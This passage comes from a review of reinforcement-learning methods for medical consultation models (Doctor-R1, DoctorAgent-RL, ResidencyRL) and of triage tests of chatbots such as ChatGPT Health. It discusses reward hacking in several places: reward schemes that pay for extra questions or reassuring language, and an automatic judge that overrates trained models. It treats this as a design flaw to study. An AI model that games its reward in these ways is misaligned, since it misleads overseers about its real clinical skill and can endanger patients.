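Baichuan-M2 learned that there was blood, asked about its colour and amount, and told him to call the emergency number immediately. It scored 0.40. The evaluation criticised it for not asking about injuries or blood thinners and for showing no empathy.

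Doctor-R1 scored 0.90. It asked how long the blood had been there, and the patient volunteered the amount. Doctor-R1 identified this as a red flag in its hidden reasoning, but still asked two more questions, one about earlier lung disease and one about injuries and blood thinners, before sending him to the nearest emergency room. Its evaluation included praise for establishing the amount, although only M2 had asked about that.

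M2 handled the emergency better. The extra questions might help the hospital, but no answer to them would have made it safe for the patient to stay at home. Doctor-R1 still did far better than several other models. GPT-4.1 never found out about the blood, and another medical model attributed the illness to a virus even after the patient had mentioned the blood.

### MAQuE: a patient who answers vaguely

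Lai and colleagues tested whole interviews with MAQuE, a benchmark of about 3,000 simulated patients from *The Dialogue That Heals* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Three of that paper's authors also worked on Doctor-R1.

MAQuE splits each patient record into separate facts and lets the simulated patient reveal at most three per answer. The patient may speak vaguely, misremember or become upset. The model can ask questions for up to ten rounds. In the benchmark's original tests, GPT-5 made the diagnosis from every model's interview, so a model couldn't make up for poor questions with good medical knowledge. GPT-5 diagnosed 40% of cases correctly from the opening complaint alone and 85% from the full record.

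Those tests gave two reasons to treat bedside manner and thoroughness separately from diagnostic skill. When the simulated patients became emotional and forgetful, GPT-4o-mini's empathy score rose from 43 to 72, but its diagnostic accuracy stayed at about 52%. When the researchers told the same model to cover the standard parts of a medical history before stopping, it asked slightly more questions, but the share of facts it uncovered fell from 40% to 35% and its accuracy fell from 51% to 49%.

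### Tone improved more than diagnosis

| | Untrained Qwen3-8B | No turn-level reward | No store | Doctor-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HealthBench, average** | 25.1 | 32.6 | 31.7 | 36.3 |
| Communication theme | 28.0 | 39.1 | 38.5 | 47.2 |
| Emergency referrals | 45.4 | 51.2 | 47.2 | 54.4 |
| Context seeking | 16.4 | 25.2 | 24.2 | 26.4 |
| Accuracy | 28.6 | 34.4 | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| **MAQuE, diagnostic accuracy** | 49.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 60.0 |
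| Facts uncovered | 33.5 | 36.1 | 34.5 | 38.5 |
| Empathy | 43.2 | 63.2 | 82.2 | 93.8 |

Training raised Doctor-R1's MAQuE scores by 51 points for empathy, 11 for diagnostic accuracy and 5 for the share of facts uncovered. On HealthBench, its communication score rose by 19 points and its accuracy score by 9. The empathy score partly measures what the model was trained to do, because MAQuE's judge and the training evaluator reward much the same reassuring language.

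The third column shows the effect of scoring each message. Adding the turn-level reward raised the scores for empathy by 31 points and diagnostic accuracy by 8, but raised those for uncovering facts by only 2.4 and seeking context by 1.2. This is decent evidence that the reward changed how the model speaks, but weak evidence that it taught the model to find missing facts. The MAQuE scores are also consistent with a sample of only 100 patients, and with a sample that small, the 8-point gain in accuracy could be due to chance.

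M2 uncovered more facts on MAQuE than Doctor-R1 (44.6% against 38.5%) but scored lower for diagnosis (57 against 60). Doctor-R1 may have chosen better questions, or it may be better at diagnosis. After one turn, Doctor-R1 scored 36 and M2 scored 26, both below the 40 that GPT-5 scored from the opening complaint. This suggests that the models made their own diagnoses in at least that comparison, so their scores would reflect both questioning and diagnostic skill.

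A cleaner experiment would separate which facts a model asks for, when it stops asking and what action it then takes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) does this with small, fully predictable simulators, which let researchers compute the best strategy but are less clinically realistic.

How much the store helps depends on what it retrieves. The HealthBench average was 31.7 with no exchanges in the prompt and fell to 22.0 with two randomly chosen ones. It was 32.2 when the prompt included similar situations but not what the doctor model had said in them. The model therefore seems to gain mainly by imitating earlier messages, so their quality matters a great deal.

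Lai and colleagues also trained a version without the veto. Of its replies, 1.8% had a negative safety score, compared with 0.8% for Doctor-R1. If these figures cover the same 500 HealthBench conversations as the main results, that is nine replies versus four, a difference that could easily be chance. The emergency referral score was 52.7 without the veto and 54.4 with it. Both differences favor the veto, but they are too small to show that it protects patients, and the judge that counted the unsafe replies was also used in training.

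Several of the paper's comparisons are unreliable. It reports an average of 33.2 for M2 on HealthBench, but scores between 8.9 and 28.2 on the seven themes. Each conversation belongs to one theme, so the average can't be higher than the best theme score. This inconsistency undermines the claim that Doctor-R1 leads M2 by 25 points on communication. M2 scored higher than Doctor-R1 on HealthBench Hard, 23.7 against 18.7. The paper also reports identical results, to two decimals on all 13 measures, for training with PPO and for a simpler version of the store, so at least one set is probably wrong.

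### What two physicians and five lay readers thought

Two licensed physicians rated 80 randomly sampled dialogues from 1 to 5. In the detailed results, which cover 40 cases, M2 averaged 4.31, Doctor-R1 4.30 and GPT-5 about 4.0. Doctor-R1 did better than M2 on information gathering (4.60 against 4.25) and safety (4.20 against 4.00), but worse on medical accuracy (4.00 against 4.50). Judging by the decimals, each model received only eight to ten ratings, so none of these differences is reliable. Doctor-R1 still came impressively close to M2 for a model a quarter the size.

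On the same cases, the evaluator's rankings had a correlation of 0.52 with GPT-4.1's but only 0.24 with the physicians', where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation with physicians is low for an evaluator whose single assessment can override everything else, though Lai and colleagues call the agreement moderately high.

Five paid readers without medical training compared pairs of conversations and preferred Doctor-R1 to four other models on coherence, staying in role, clarity and empathy. However, MAQuE's automatic judge scored Doctor-R1 lower than M2 on staying in role, at 70 against 97. The readers may have let a warm tone influence their other ratings, or the judge may have been too strict about format.

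### DoctorAgent-RL: a fixed price for each answer

DoctorAgent-RL, an earlier system by Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also rewards individual questions but doesn't rate their tone or reasoning. Its policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first imitates 1,000 consultations and then trains with GRPO and a simulated patient. The reward has three parts:

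- **Diagnosis and advice:** up to 5 points each, depending on how many words match the reference answer.
- **Questions:** +1 each time the patient answers normally, and −2 each time the patient refuses.
- **Rules:** −2 for a badly formatted question, and −5 for failing to give a diagnosis in time.

A sympathetic phrase earns nothing here, which removes one form of reward hacking, but any question that the patient answers earns the same point. With ten turns available, a model that asks three questions and then matches the reference perfectly gets 13 points, while one that asks nine questions and matches half the words in each part gets 14. Word matching is also a poor measure of medical correctness. "Heart attack" shares no word with its synonym "myocardial infarction", while "stable angina" gets half marks when the answer is "unstable angina", which is an emergency.

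Each training consultation has a random limit of two to ten turns, and the system tells the model how many remain. A version trained with a fixed limit scored only 1.2% lower when tested at that limit, but it kept using the same number of turns when the limit changed. Random limits therefore taught the model to adapt to the number of turns available. They don't teach it to stop early for an emergency, because the model gets no reward for unused turns.

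Feng and colleagues also tested their model on real people, which Lai and colleagues did not. Twenty patients, from their twenties to their eighties, consulted it online about their own health problems, which covered 15 common types of disease. Professional evaluators scored the conversations, and the model's diagnosis exactly matched the reference diagnosis in 14 of 20 cases (70%). With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. The paper reports no result for a doctor or another model with the same patients, so we can't tell whether 70% is good for these cases.

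The test shows that a model trained on simulated patients can hold a useful conversation with real ones. It gives much weaker support to the paper's claim to have bridged the gap between simulation and reality. It also has no separate result for urgent cases.

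## ResidencyRL: training on the whole encounter

ResidencyRL, a training method that Google published in August 2026, gives one score to a whole consultation, including the notes and treatment plan that the model writes at the end, whereas Doctor-R1 learns from a separate score for each message. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) used the method to train Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's general models. They made some of the simulated patients deliberately difficult, so that the model had to work to get the facts it needed.

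### What a slice of dialogue leaves out

Liévin and colleagues criticise Baichuan's developers for splitting the consultation into slices to train M2 and into four stages to train M3. They argue that feedback on single turns can't teach a model to make decisions about timing, such as when to stop asking questions and act, which are some of the most important a doctor makes. M2's training had this weakness, since it could reward the model at every turn for asking another sensible question, even in an emergency.

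An encounter in ResidencyRL can include up to 60 patient messages and eight tool calls. The tools let the model read the patient's chart and submit a diagnosis, a ranked list of alternatives, a level of urgency, a management plan, a plain-language summary for the patient and a clinical note. The model also decides when to end the encounter. A single reward covers all of this, so training can credit a good question for the better plan it made possible, which couldn't happen in M2 or M3.

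### Patients who hold something back

The training cases are synthetic. For each patient, the system draws an age, sex, ethnicity and location from American statistics, along with personality traits and a score for how much effort the patient puts into answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro, another Google model, then writes the medical record, the correct diagnosis and a ranked list of alternatives. It takes the findings from DDXPlus, a public dataset for automatic diagnosis, so that it doesn't invent links between symptoms and diseases. A separate language model accepts, corrects or rejects each case. The paper doesn't describe doctors reviewing the training cases.

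Most of the cases, 49,870 of them, are ordinary online consultations about 81 complaints, from coughs to repeat prescriptions. Another 5,000 each depend on one hidden fact. For example, Wendi is a 33-year-old office administrator whose lips have been swelling since last night. Two weeks ago she started taking lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can cause dangerous swelling. She doesn't mention it if the doctor model asks a general question about her medical history. If the model asks about her medicines, she mentions "a blood pressure pill", and she names it only when asked for the exact name or type. In other cases the hidden fact is a trip to a region with malaria, or that a severe headache came on suddenly.

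The remaining 2,583 cases are adversarial and cover nine kinds of danger, including emergencies, abuse, mental health crises and patients who try to manipulate the doctor. A patient with a concealed emergency plays down the symptoms, blames them on something harmless and resists going to hospital. At the easiest of three difficulty levels, the patient stops hiding the emergency after one direct question. At the hardest, the patient keeps up the deception for several turns and deflects direct questions until the model has probed persistently and with empathy.

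The team trained Gemini 3.5 Flash and also used it to play the patients. The simulated patient keeps its replies under about 50 words and checks each draft for eleven known faults, such as being too cooperative. It has no access to the doctor model's reasoning, tool calls or rubric, so it can't accidentally confirm a suspected diagnosis.

If the doctor model asks several questions at once, the simulated patient is supposed to answer only the first. This should teach the model to ask one question at a time, but it doesn't seem to have worked well. Oncologists who later reviewed 100 of the trained model's consultations found that it kept putting several questions into one message, which could overwhelm a person who may have cancer. Wendi, the simulated patient in the printed conversation, also breaks the rule by sometimes answering two questions at once.

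### How the points add up

When an encounter ends, Gemini 3.1 Pro judges it on 26 scales, nearly all of which run from 1 to 5. It does so in eight separate calls, each of which covers one topic and includes the correct answer to the case. The system converts the marks into a score out of 3 and subtracts penalties of up to 3 points:

reward = 3 × (weighted average of the six parts) − penalties

| Part of the encounter | Maximum points | What it covers |
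|---|---|---|
| Management | 1.00 | overall quality (0.30), urgency (0.20), safety (0.20), tests, treatment and follow-up (0.10 each) |
| Diagnosis | 0.67 | the diagnosis and its alternatives |
| History-taking | 0.33 | symptoms, medicines and past illness, lifestyle, exposures |
| Communication | 0.33 | building a relationship, gathering information, responding to emotion |
| Notes | 0.33 | nine qualities of a good clinical note |
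| Style | 0.33 | natural questions, no repetition, a proper ending |

The team adapted most of these scales from published instruments for assessing doctors and their notes, and wrote its own for history-taking and style. Using the same scales for every patient ensures that escalation and safety-netting are always assessed, whereas a rubric generator can omit them. Safety-netting is part of the follow-up scale, which is worth only 0.10 points. Well-written notes are worth more than the right level of urgency, but a serious mistake about urgency would also lower the marks for the plan's safety and overall quality.

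The penalties are much larger than these amounts. The model loses 2 points for inventing clinical details, 3 for recommending something harmful, 2 for revealing the internal management plan to the patient, and 1 for any other safety problem. In adversarial cases, it also loses 2 points for missing an essential question, and 3 for missing a red flag or assigning less urgency than the case requires.

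### Safety as a near-veto in a few cases

Safety is therefore one of the scored components, and in adversarial cases it is almost a requirement. The penalty for missing a red flag in these cases equals the maximum score for an encounter, so an otherwise perfect consultation that misses one scores 0. An encounter without penalties can't score lower than that.

Unlike multiplying by zero, subtracting a penalty preserves the differences between penalised encounters. Suppose two encounters both miss a red flag but would otherwise have earned 2.5 and 1.0 points. They score −0.5 and −2.0, so GRPO can still favour the better one. The cap on penalties creates a smaller problem, because once an encounter has lost 3 points, inventing a medical history doesn't lower its score any further.

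The special penalties rarely apply, because adversarial cases make up only 2% of the training mix. The man with chest pressure could also appear in an ordinary case. Suppose one version of the model interviews him perfectly but doesn't send him to hospital, and gets the lowest mark for urgency, safety and overall quality of the plan. It loses 0.70 points and scores 2.30. Another version sends him to hospital immediately, and gets the lowest marks for history-taking and communication but full marks for everything else. It scores 2.33.

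In this invented comparison, the version with the potentially fatal omission scores almost the same as the one with the curt interview. The judge could deduct a further point for "other safety" problems, which would lower the first version's score to 1.30. In an adversarial case, the same encounter would score −0.70. It would make sense to apply the penalties for missed red flags and insufficient urgency to every case that involves an emergency, whether or not the patient is difficult.

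### Which question earned the points?

You can't tell from a single score which of twenty questions was useful. GRPO handles this by comparing several encounters with the same patient. Suppose the model talks to Wendi eight times. In three encounters it asks for the name of her pill and scores 2.6, and in the other five it doesn't and scores 1.8. The average is 2.1, so training makes every message in the first three encounters more likely, with a weight of +0.5, and every message in the other five less likely, with a weight of −0.3.

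If the model also asked about recent dental work in all eight encounters, the pushes on that question cancel out, because 3 × 0.5 equals 5 × 0.3, and this useless question doesn't become less likely. The question about the pill gets only positive pushes, so this useful question becomes more likely without anyone scoring it separately. If the dental question had happened to occur mostly in the good encounters, training would have encouraged it too, and only practice on many more cases would correct that.

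When M3's developers tried GRPO with one reward for the whole consultation, their model repeated more and more questions, so they built SPAR. ResidencyRL doesn't penalize single steps. Its mark for avoiding repetition is worth only 0.08 points, so the main restraint is a penalty for length, which rises from 0.1 points at 30 turns to 1.0 at 40. Liévin and colleagues report that without the length penalty, the model goes through every symptom instead of following up a suspected diagnosis.

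The length penalty doesn't affect most encounters, though. Their median length grew from about 18 to 23 turns over the first 100 training steps, well short of 30. Up to that point, the reward doesn't directly penalize an additional question, even if the patient is having a heart attack.

### What the model learned to do

Liévin and colleagues compared the model before and after training on 200 new ordinary cases and 200 new adversarial ones.

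| Measure | Ordinary cases, before → after | Adversarial cases, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle history (1–5) | 1.31 → 2.64 | 1.57 → 2.67 |
| Medicines and past illness (1–5) | 3.00 → 3.58 | 2.63 → 3.43 |
| Description of symptoms (1–5) | 3.85 → 4.34 | 3.86 → 4.43 |
| Essential question missed | not measured | 65.5% → 43.5% |
| Red flag missed | not measured | 45.5% → 31.5% |
| Urgency rated 4 or 5 | 93.5% → 98.5% | 90.0% → 96.5% |
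| Less urgency than the case requires | not measured | 4.0% → 4.5% |
| Follow-up plan (1–5) | 4.52 → 4.90 | 4.35 → 4.82 |
| Diagnosis rated 4 or 5 | 86.4% → 88.4% | 81.0% → 88.0% |

History-taking improved most. The model now asks about work, home life and habits, which it had almost entirely neglected before, but its score for this is still below the midpoint of the scale. Diagnosis improved by 2 points in ordinary cases and 7 in adversarial ones, though the uncertainty ranges overlap in both kinds of case.

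The results on escalation are harder to interpret. After training, the model missed far fewer red flags, but it assigned too little urgency to nine patients, compared with eight before. It also still missed a red flag in 63 of the 200 adversarial cases. One explanation is that both versions often chose a high level of urgency without finding out exactly what was wrong. This protects those patients, but it would also send other people to hospital needlessly, and the paper gives no separate rate for needless referrals.

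The follow-up score measures what the model writes in its plan, which the patient may never read. In Wendi's case, the model correctly classified the swelling as an emergency and planned to stop lisinopril immediately and send her to hospital. But its last message to her says that it can't give a final diagnosis and that "a provider will be with you shortly". This is reasonable if a clinician takes over within minutes. If not, Wendi is at home with swollen lips and doesn't know that she shouldn't take her next pill. The model can submit a summary for the patient, but the printed example doesn't contain one. The penalty for revealing the management plan may also discourage the model from telling her to stop the drug.

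The paper also reports scores of 4.92 and 4.79 for "safety-netting", but none of the reward's management scales has that name. One of them rates the safety of the plan, so the label may be a mistake, and the follow-up score is a better guide to safety-netting.

All these results come from the same simulator, case-writing process and judge used in training. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that the results mainly confirm that the model learned to earn its reward, and they treat tests from outside the training system as their main evidence.

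### Tests with other simulated patients

Of the outside tests, CRAFT-MD comes closest to isolating the value of the model's questions. The model diagnoses the same patients twice, once from a complete description and once from its own interview. When the model had to interview the patient and state a diagnosis in its own words, training raised its accuracy from 58.1% to 62.8%. But its accuracy from the complete description also rose, from 81.3% to 84.5%, so 3.2 of the 4.7 points may not come from better questions. The trained model was still about 22 points less accurate when it interviewed the patient than when it had the complete description.

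On AgentClinic, another test with simulated patients, diagnostic accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.6% on cases from exam questions and from 53.5% to 60.0% on cases from hospital records. Either gain could be due to chance. On the hospital cases, the model also averaged 15.8 turns, up from 11.2.

The model improved more clearly at planning care. In a test where each simulated patient returns for three visits, its score for management reasoning rose from 80.1% to 88.4%, while its score for diagnosis and management hardly changed. In 300 cancer cases, it did better on completeness and clinical accuracy, but its lead on safety and triage was too small to rule out chance.

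### Physicians preferred the trained model

Board-certified physicians compared conversations from the trained and untrained models in 97 cases designed by other clinicians, without knowing which model was which. Both models used prompts and tools that Google had tuned for the untrained one, which makes the result more impressive.

| Aspect | Preferred the trained model | No preference |
|---|---|---|
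| Overall impression | 87.6% | 2.1% |
| Completeness of the history | 90.7% | not given |
| Management plan | 75.3% | not given |
| Diagnosis | 66.0% | not given |
| Safety of the plan | 42.3% | 54.6% |
| Empathy and tone | 29.9% | 62% |

This is good evidence that the improvement is real, and it doesn't depend on the judge that supplied the reward. However, the physicians' preference was strongest on thoroughness, and a physician reading a transcript doesn't have to answer the questions as a patient would. The physicians usually had no preference on safety.

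One case shows why a thorough note can be unreliable. A 64-year-old man had lost his speech twice that morning, and his wife had noticed that his face looked odd. These symptoms suggest a temporary blockage of blood flow to the brain and a high risk of stroke. The untrained model asked one three-part question and ended the conversation. It then listed high blood pressure and diabetes in its note without having asked about either. The patient did have both, but a doctor can't safely rely on a note that contains guesses.

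The trained model took about ten turns to learn about his blood pressure, diabetes and medicines, and his father's fatal stroke, before directing him to an emergency department. The reviewing physician preferred its history and plan, but asked whether in such an emergency it is better to take more history or send the patient immediately. Liévin and colleagues reply that the additional questions caused no meaningful delay. Ten quick messages may not have delayed him much, but the model still asked its questions before referring him, as Doctor-R1 did with the man who had coughed up blood.

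The physicians' choices also show that the automatic judge exaggerates how much the model improved. In the 12 cases where the physicians did not prefer the trained model, the judge still typically scored it 0.31 points higher than the untrained one on a five-point scale. The difference was 0.61 where they did prefer it, so the judge can pick out the larger improvements. The paper suggests that training against similar automatic judges caused the bias.

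### Did the difficult patients make the difference?

The paper links the hidden-fact cases to better history-taking, and the adversarial cases to fewer missed red flags. This is plausible, but the only evidence is that a model trained on those cases improved in both ways. The team didn't train a version without them for comparison. It also didn't train one on slices or stages of the same encounters, so it hasn't directly tested its main objection to Baichuan's method.

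In the paper's one ablation, the researchers tested whether examples could replace training by putting five of the best encounters from the training run into the untrained model's prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the history-taking score rose from 0.40 to 0.52, more than half of the improvement from full training, which reached 0.62. The management score rose only from 0.83 to 0.84, compared with 0.93 after training. This suggests that a model can learn to ask more questions from a few examples but needs training to write better management plans.

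Language models play the patients in all of the tests, including the outside tests, which use different cases and sometimes a different simulator. Liévin and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the skills transfer to real care, and they call for trials with human actors and real patients.

### How real patients differ from simulated ones

Physicians judged 99 of 100 ResidencyRL encounters realistic, which the team takes as a sign that the simulator is good enough to teach transferable skills. Ratings were less favorable in a smaller study, *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), in which six clinicians interviewed simulated psychiatric patients themselves. One found the patients very realistic, four moderately realistic and one slightly realistic. The figures aren't directly comparable because the simulators differ, but interviewing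 a simulated patient allows clinicians to test it in ways that reading a transcript doesn't.

Simulated patients can also be unrealistic as a group even when each conversation is believable. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 language models answer psychiatric questionnaires as patients. Among real people with the same total score, one may sleep badly and eat normally while another does the reverse. The simulated patients tended to report nearly every symptom at a middling level, and varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents. Using larger models, different prompts or published personas didn't remove the problem, but using real symptom profiles reduced it. ResidencyRL's detailed patient records may help in the same way, but language models wrote those records too.

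Simulated patients also tend to say too much. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) identifies oversharing and lack of variety as their most common problems. Outside medicine, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that customer-service models completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers volunteered all the relevant information at the start and stayed patient when the models made mistakes.

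ResidencyRL's hidden facts are a sensible answer to oversharing. Withholding is also common among real patients. *MedDialBench* (2026), a test with uncooperative simulated patients, cites a survey in which 60 to 81% of patients said they had kept relevant information from a clinician, though not necessarily at every visit. Resistance is worth practising too, since counsellors who trained with simulated patients in *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025) found them realistic but too ready to change.

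The simulated patients still withhold information more predictably than real patients do. Wendi knows the name of her pill and will give it as soon as the model asks the right question. *MTDiag* (2026), a dataset of diagnostic conversations, points out that real patients also misunderstand questions, forget things and struggle to describe what they feel. A real Wendi might not know the name, or might say she takes no medicines because she doesn't count a daily pill. Asking again wouldn't help, but asking her to fetch the packet might. Clinicians reviewing the altered simulator in *Think Like a Doctor* found simulated patients more realistic when they described their symptoms less precisely.

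A patient may also open up without being asked a question. In the study with six clinicians, one remarked that the patient couldn't fight their way out of the numbness, and the patient responded more fully than they had to the previous question. ResidencyRL's most difficult patients respond to empathy as well as persistence, but those with a hidden fact reveal it only when asked a direct and specific question. Training with them teaches a model to ask for the exact name of a drug, which is useful, but not how to win the trust of someone who is ashamed to mention it.

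Much of this evidence comes from psychiatry or customer service. Privacy rules make real consultations hard to study, so *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026), for example, compares simulated patients with actors. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a more direct comparison on ordinary medical problems. The researchers ran a trial with members of the public, then replaced the participants with language models. The models chose the right level of care more often than people had, and their results only weakly predicted which cases people would find difficult.

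## Emergency and follow-up advice tested outside the training loop

Most of the results so far come from the teams that built the rewards, and nearly all involve simulated patients or fixed conversations. Other researchers have tested whether language models send people to hospital in an emergency, but they mainly chose products and general models that the public already uses. None of the triage tests below included Baichuan's models, Doctor-R1, or the models trained with ORBIT, ConRub-Med or ResidencyRL. The developers of the general models may also have used rubrics, but these studies don't establish that. The tests can therefore show how far to trust a capable model in an emergency, but not how rubric training affected it.

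### ChatGPT Health and two kinds of emergency

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for the public's health questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days of the launch in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They describe it as developed alongside HealthBench, but this doesn't mean that OpenAI trained it on HealthBench's criteria or any other rubric.

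The team wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests. The researchers then varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether a friend or relative had offered a misleading opinion. This produced 16 variants of each description and 960 replies in all. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency:

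- **A:** stay at home and watch the symptoms
- **B:** book a doctor's appointment for the coming weeks
- **C:** have a doctor look at it in the next day or two
- **D:** leave for an emergency department immediately

Three physicians independently set the correct level for each description. For half of the descriptions they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

ChatGPT Health advised too little urgency in 33 of 64 replies about clear emergencies (51.6%), choosing level C each time. It advised too much urgency in 83 of 128 replies about people who could have stayed at home (64.8%), mostly by telling them to book an appointment, but it sent none of them to an emergency department. It did better between these extremes, with 93% of replies correct at level B and 77% at level C.

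The 64 emergency replies cover only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 replies about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health made no such errors. The 51.6% error rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general, and better evidence of a narrower weakness with illnesses that are dangerous because they are getting worse.

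The asthma patient had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. In the version with test results, the patient's blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised. ChatGPT Health identified this as an early sign of inadequate breathing but then discounted it, partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". That reply would have earned full points on a rubric criterion such as "identifies the raised carbon dioxide as a warning sign".

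Other people's opinions also affected the advice. In cases with two acceptable levels, replies changed level more often when the case included a remark such as a friend saying it was nothing serious (13.3%, up from 3.3%). ResidencyRL's adversarial patients, who blame their symptoms on something harmless, give a model practice with a similar problem.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found another fault in the banner that links users to a suicide crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without test results but in none of the 16 that added normal results, even though normal blood tests give no information about suicide risk. The banner belongs to the platform, so grading only the model's reply against a rubric would not have revealed this.

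### OpenAI's objection and a replication

OpenAI's spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, OpenAI also said that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, that only a limited number of people had access, and that it was still improving safety before a wider release.

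The objection has some merit, because the test prompt told the model to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much this mattered by running one variant of each of the 60 descriptions on six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not include ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region.

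The study used the original wording and a rewrite in a patient's voice that kept all the facts. With each wording, the models either chose a letter or answered freely. Two of the six tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then served as judges, converting the free answers to letters.

| Wording and type of answer | Acceptable level, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency descriptions |
|---|---|---|
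| Original, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's voice, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's voice, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The last two rows use identical patient messages, yet under-triage is more than twice as common when the models answer freely. Every free answer that counted as under-triage in the third row advised same-day care, which the judges classed as level C. In the ketoacidosis case without blood results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if they were high or if the patient couldn't check them. The judges scored only the main recommendation, which seems harsh because a patient without a meter who followed the advice would go to hospital.

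In a smaller experiment, the same team used its own asthma case and found the opposite. Gemini 3.1 Pro sent the patient to emergency care in 25 of 25 runs when it answered freely, but in none of 25 when it had to choose a lettered option. Models don't consistently do better with either format, so a single under-triage rate means little unless the answer format is also reported.

Format does not fully explain the results. With the original prompt, the six models recommended the emergency department for the asthma patient with raised carbon dioxide in all 12 runs. With the same kind of prompt, ChatGPT Health did so in only 3 of 16 variants. This may be partly because it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, a small model.

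The asthma patient without test results is harder to judge. The six models sent this patient to the emergency department in at most a third of runs, whatever the format, but the physician who audited the replication didn't agree that this was the only safe choice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also point out that ChatGPT Health missed only one of the four emergency descriptions in the single variant they reran. That variant makes ChatGPT Health look better than it was, because of its 16 answers to this asthma case, only the one in that variant was correct.

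In the replication, each test ended after the model's first answer, so the patient could not reply. By a keyword count, 60% of the free answers made urgency depend on something that the patient had to check or report, and 37% asked a question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend a test with several turns in which researchers script the patient's answers in advance. The model could then use the replies to its questions, and no second language model would have to invent them.

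### Other triage tests

Rates of under-triage are lower in most other tests, though the cases and definitions vary. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared 150 replies from each of three general models to questions about breathing and lung problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of its replies, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. Over-triage varied less between the models, at 5.3%, 6.7% and 7.3% respectively.

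In that study's high-risk scenarios, the models' under-triage rates rose to 8%, 16% and 22%, and they recognised all the warning signs in 88%, 78% and 68% of replies, respectively. The models that missed signs more often also sent fewer people to urgent care, which supports including red flags in a rubric. The ChatGPT Health asthma replies support scoring the decision as well, since a model can recognise a sign and still draw the wrong conclusion.

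Wording may matter more in some specialties than the replication suggests. *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* tested one language model on 80 invented cases, written in the style of a patient, a general physician and an orthopaedic specialist. Two surgeons scored the replies without knowing which style had produced them. The patient style led to the highest rate of safety-critical errors, especially failures to recognise urgency. A policy trained on tidy case descriptions could have the same weakness.

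*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* tested a complete assistant for patients. The study may not be independent of the assistant's developer. The researchers set limits in advance of 5% for urgent under-triage and 30% for over-triage, and required the whole margin of error to fall below them. The assistant under-triaged 28 of 406 urgent cases (6.9%), missing the first limit, and over-triaged 40 of 364 less urgent ones (11.0%), easily meeting the second. It also under-triaged 18.4% of cases that needed a doctor but not urgently, missing a limit of 15%.

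Those limits make explicit a judgement that most rubrics leave vague. The researchers would accept a much higher rate of needless urgency than of missed urgency, but they limited both.

### Why rewarding referral alone leads to over-triage

Suppose a rubric gives 9 points for sending an emergency to hospital and has no criterion against sending anyone else. For patients with harmless headaches, a reply that sends them to hospital scores the same as one that doesn't, if the rest of the reply is equally good, so GRPO makes referral neither more nor less likely. For patients with a bleed in the brain, GRPO makes referral more likely. The policy often can't distinguish the two groups by their first message, so training on the emergencies will also make it send more of the harmless cases to hospital.

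A penalty for needless referral changes the calculation. Let p be the chance that a patient has an emergency, and N the number of points that a needless referral costs. If everything else in the rubrics stays the same, a referral changes the score on average by:

expected gain = 9p − N(1 − p)

The policy gains from referring whenever p is greater than N/(9 + N). With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so the policy gains from sending a patient to hospital even for a one-in-a-million chance of an emergency. The threshold is 10% with a penalty of 1 point and 25% with 3 points. With 9 points, the weights are equal and the threshold is 50%, so the policy would learn to keep a patient with a 40% chance of a brain bleed at home.

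Doctors act on much smaller chances of a heart attack or a bleed, so even the 1-point penalty may be too large for these conditions. If designers use whole numbers up to 10, as in most of the rubrics described here, they can't set a threshold above zero but below 9%.

A better approach is to judge the referral by the information available when the model made it. A criterion could read "sends the patient to hospital although nothing in the conversation suggests an emergency". A model that refers someone with a sudden, severe headache would then not be penalized if the scan turned out to be normal. Clinicians could also mark two levels of urgency as acceptable in borderline cases, as they did for ChatGPT Health.

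In the ChatGPT Health study, over-triage of people who could stay at home was 95.3% when the description contained only symptoms and 34.4% when it included findings. The study used the same correct triage level for both versions. But advising a patient with a sore throat to get tested for a bacterial infection is less clearly a mistake when no test has been done than when one has already come back negative. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' criticism of the emergency cases without test results also applies here.

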